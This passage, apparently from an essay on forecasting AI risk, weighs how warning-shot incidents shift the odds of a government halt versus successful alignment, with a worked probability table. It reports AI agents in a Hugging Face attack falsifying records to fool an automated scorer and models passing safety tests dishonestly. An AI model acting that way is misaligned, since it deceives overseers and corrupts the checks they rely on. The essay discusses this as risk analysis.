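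How much a model's concealment should shift the comparison depends mostly on when people discover it. If routine tests catch a deceptive model before release, the bad news about the model may be roughly offset by the evidence that the tests work. If the company finds out by accident a year later, nobody can know how many other models have passed the same tests dishonestly.

The Hugging Face agents fall in between. Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that the investigators found the falsified records only on their second-to-last day. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people, and their attempts were fairly obvious. But the same techniques altered records that people might read, and she can't rule out that better forgeries went unnoticed. She calls the attack a major warning shot and isn't sure there will be another as clear, because future agents could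 hide their tracks better. A strength of about 2/3 seems reasonable and would lower 15% to about 11%.

### Incidents that change both estimates

A serious incident can both frighten governments and show that alignment is going badly. Take the forecaster from the earlier example whose total chance of a good outcome was 16.1%. Suppose an incident is twice as likely if governments are going to sign as if they aren't and, with or without a halt, two-thirds as likely if alignment will succeed as if it will fail.

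| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Governments sign in time | 5% | 9.5% |
| The halt holds, if signed | 50% | 50% |
| It ends safely, if it holds | 60% | 50% |
| Timely alignment without a lasting halt | 15% | 10.5% |
| Success by way of a halt | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| Success without a lasting halt | 14.6% | 10.0% |
| Total chance of a good outcome | 16.1% | 12.4% |

The halt route goes from about a tenth as likely as alignment to almost a quarter as likely, but the total chance of a good outcome falls. A campaigner who reports only the halt's gain relative to alignment leaves out that fall.

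The incident, however, only revealed an existing difficulty with alignment. If the forecaster had known about that difficulty but the incident had not frightened governments, the total would have been 11.5%. The governments' fright therefore added about 0.9 percentage points.

More harm doesn't always produce more political will, and an incident that kills millions of people could make a halt less likely. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers a pandemic that somebody causes with AI's help. Scientists might never prove where the disease came from, let alone that AI had contributed, and governments might respond by paying for more AI to develop vaccines. Governments could also be too busy caring for the sick to negotiate, while AI companies continued training models.
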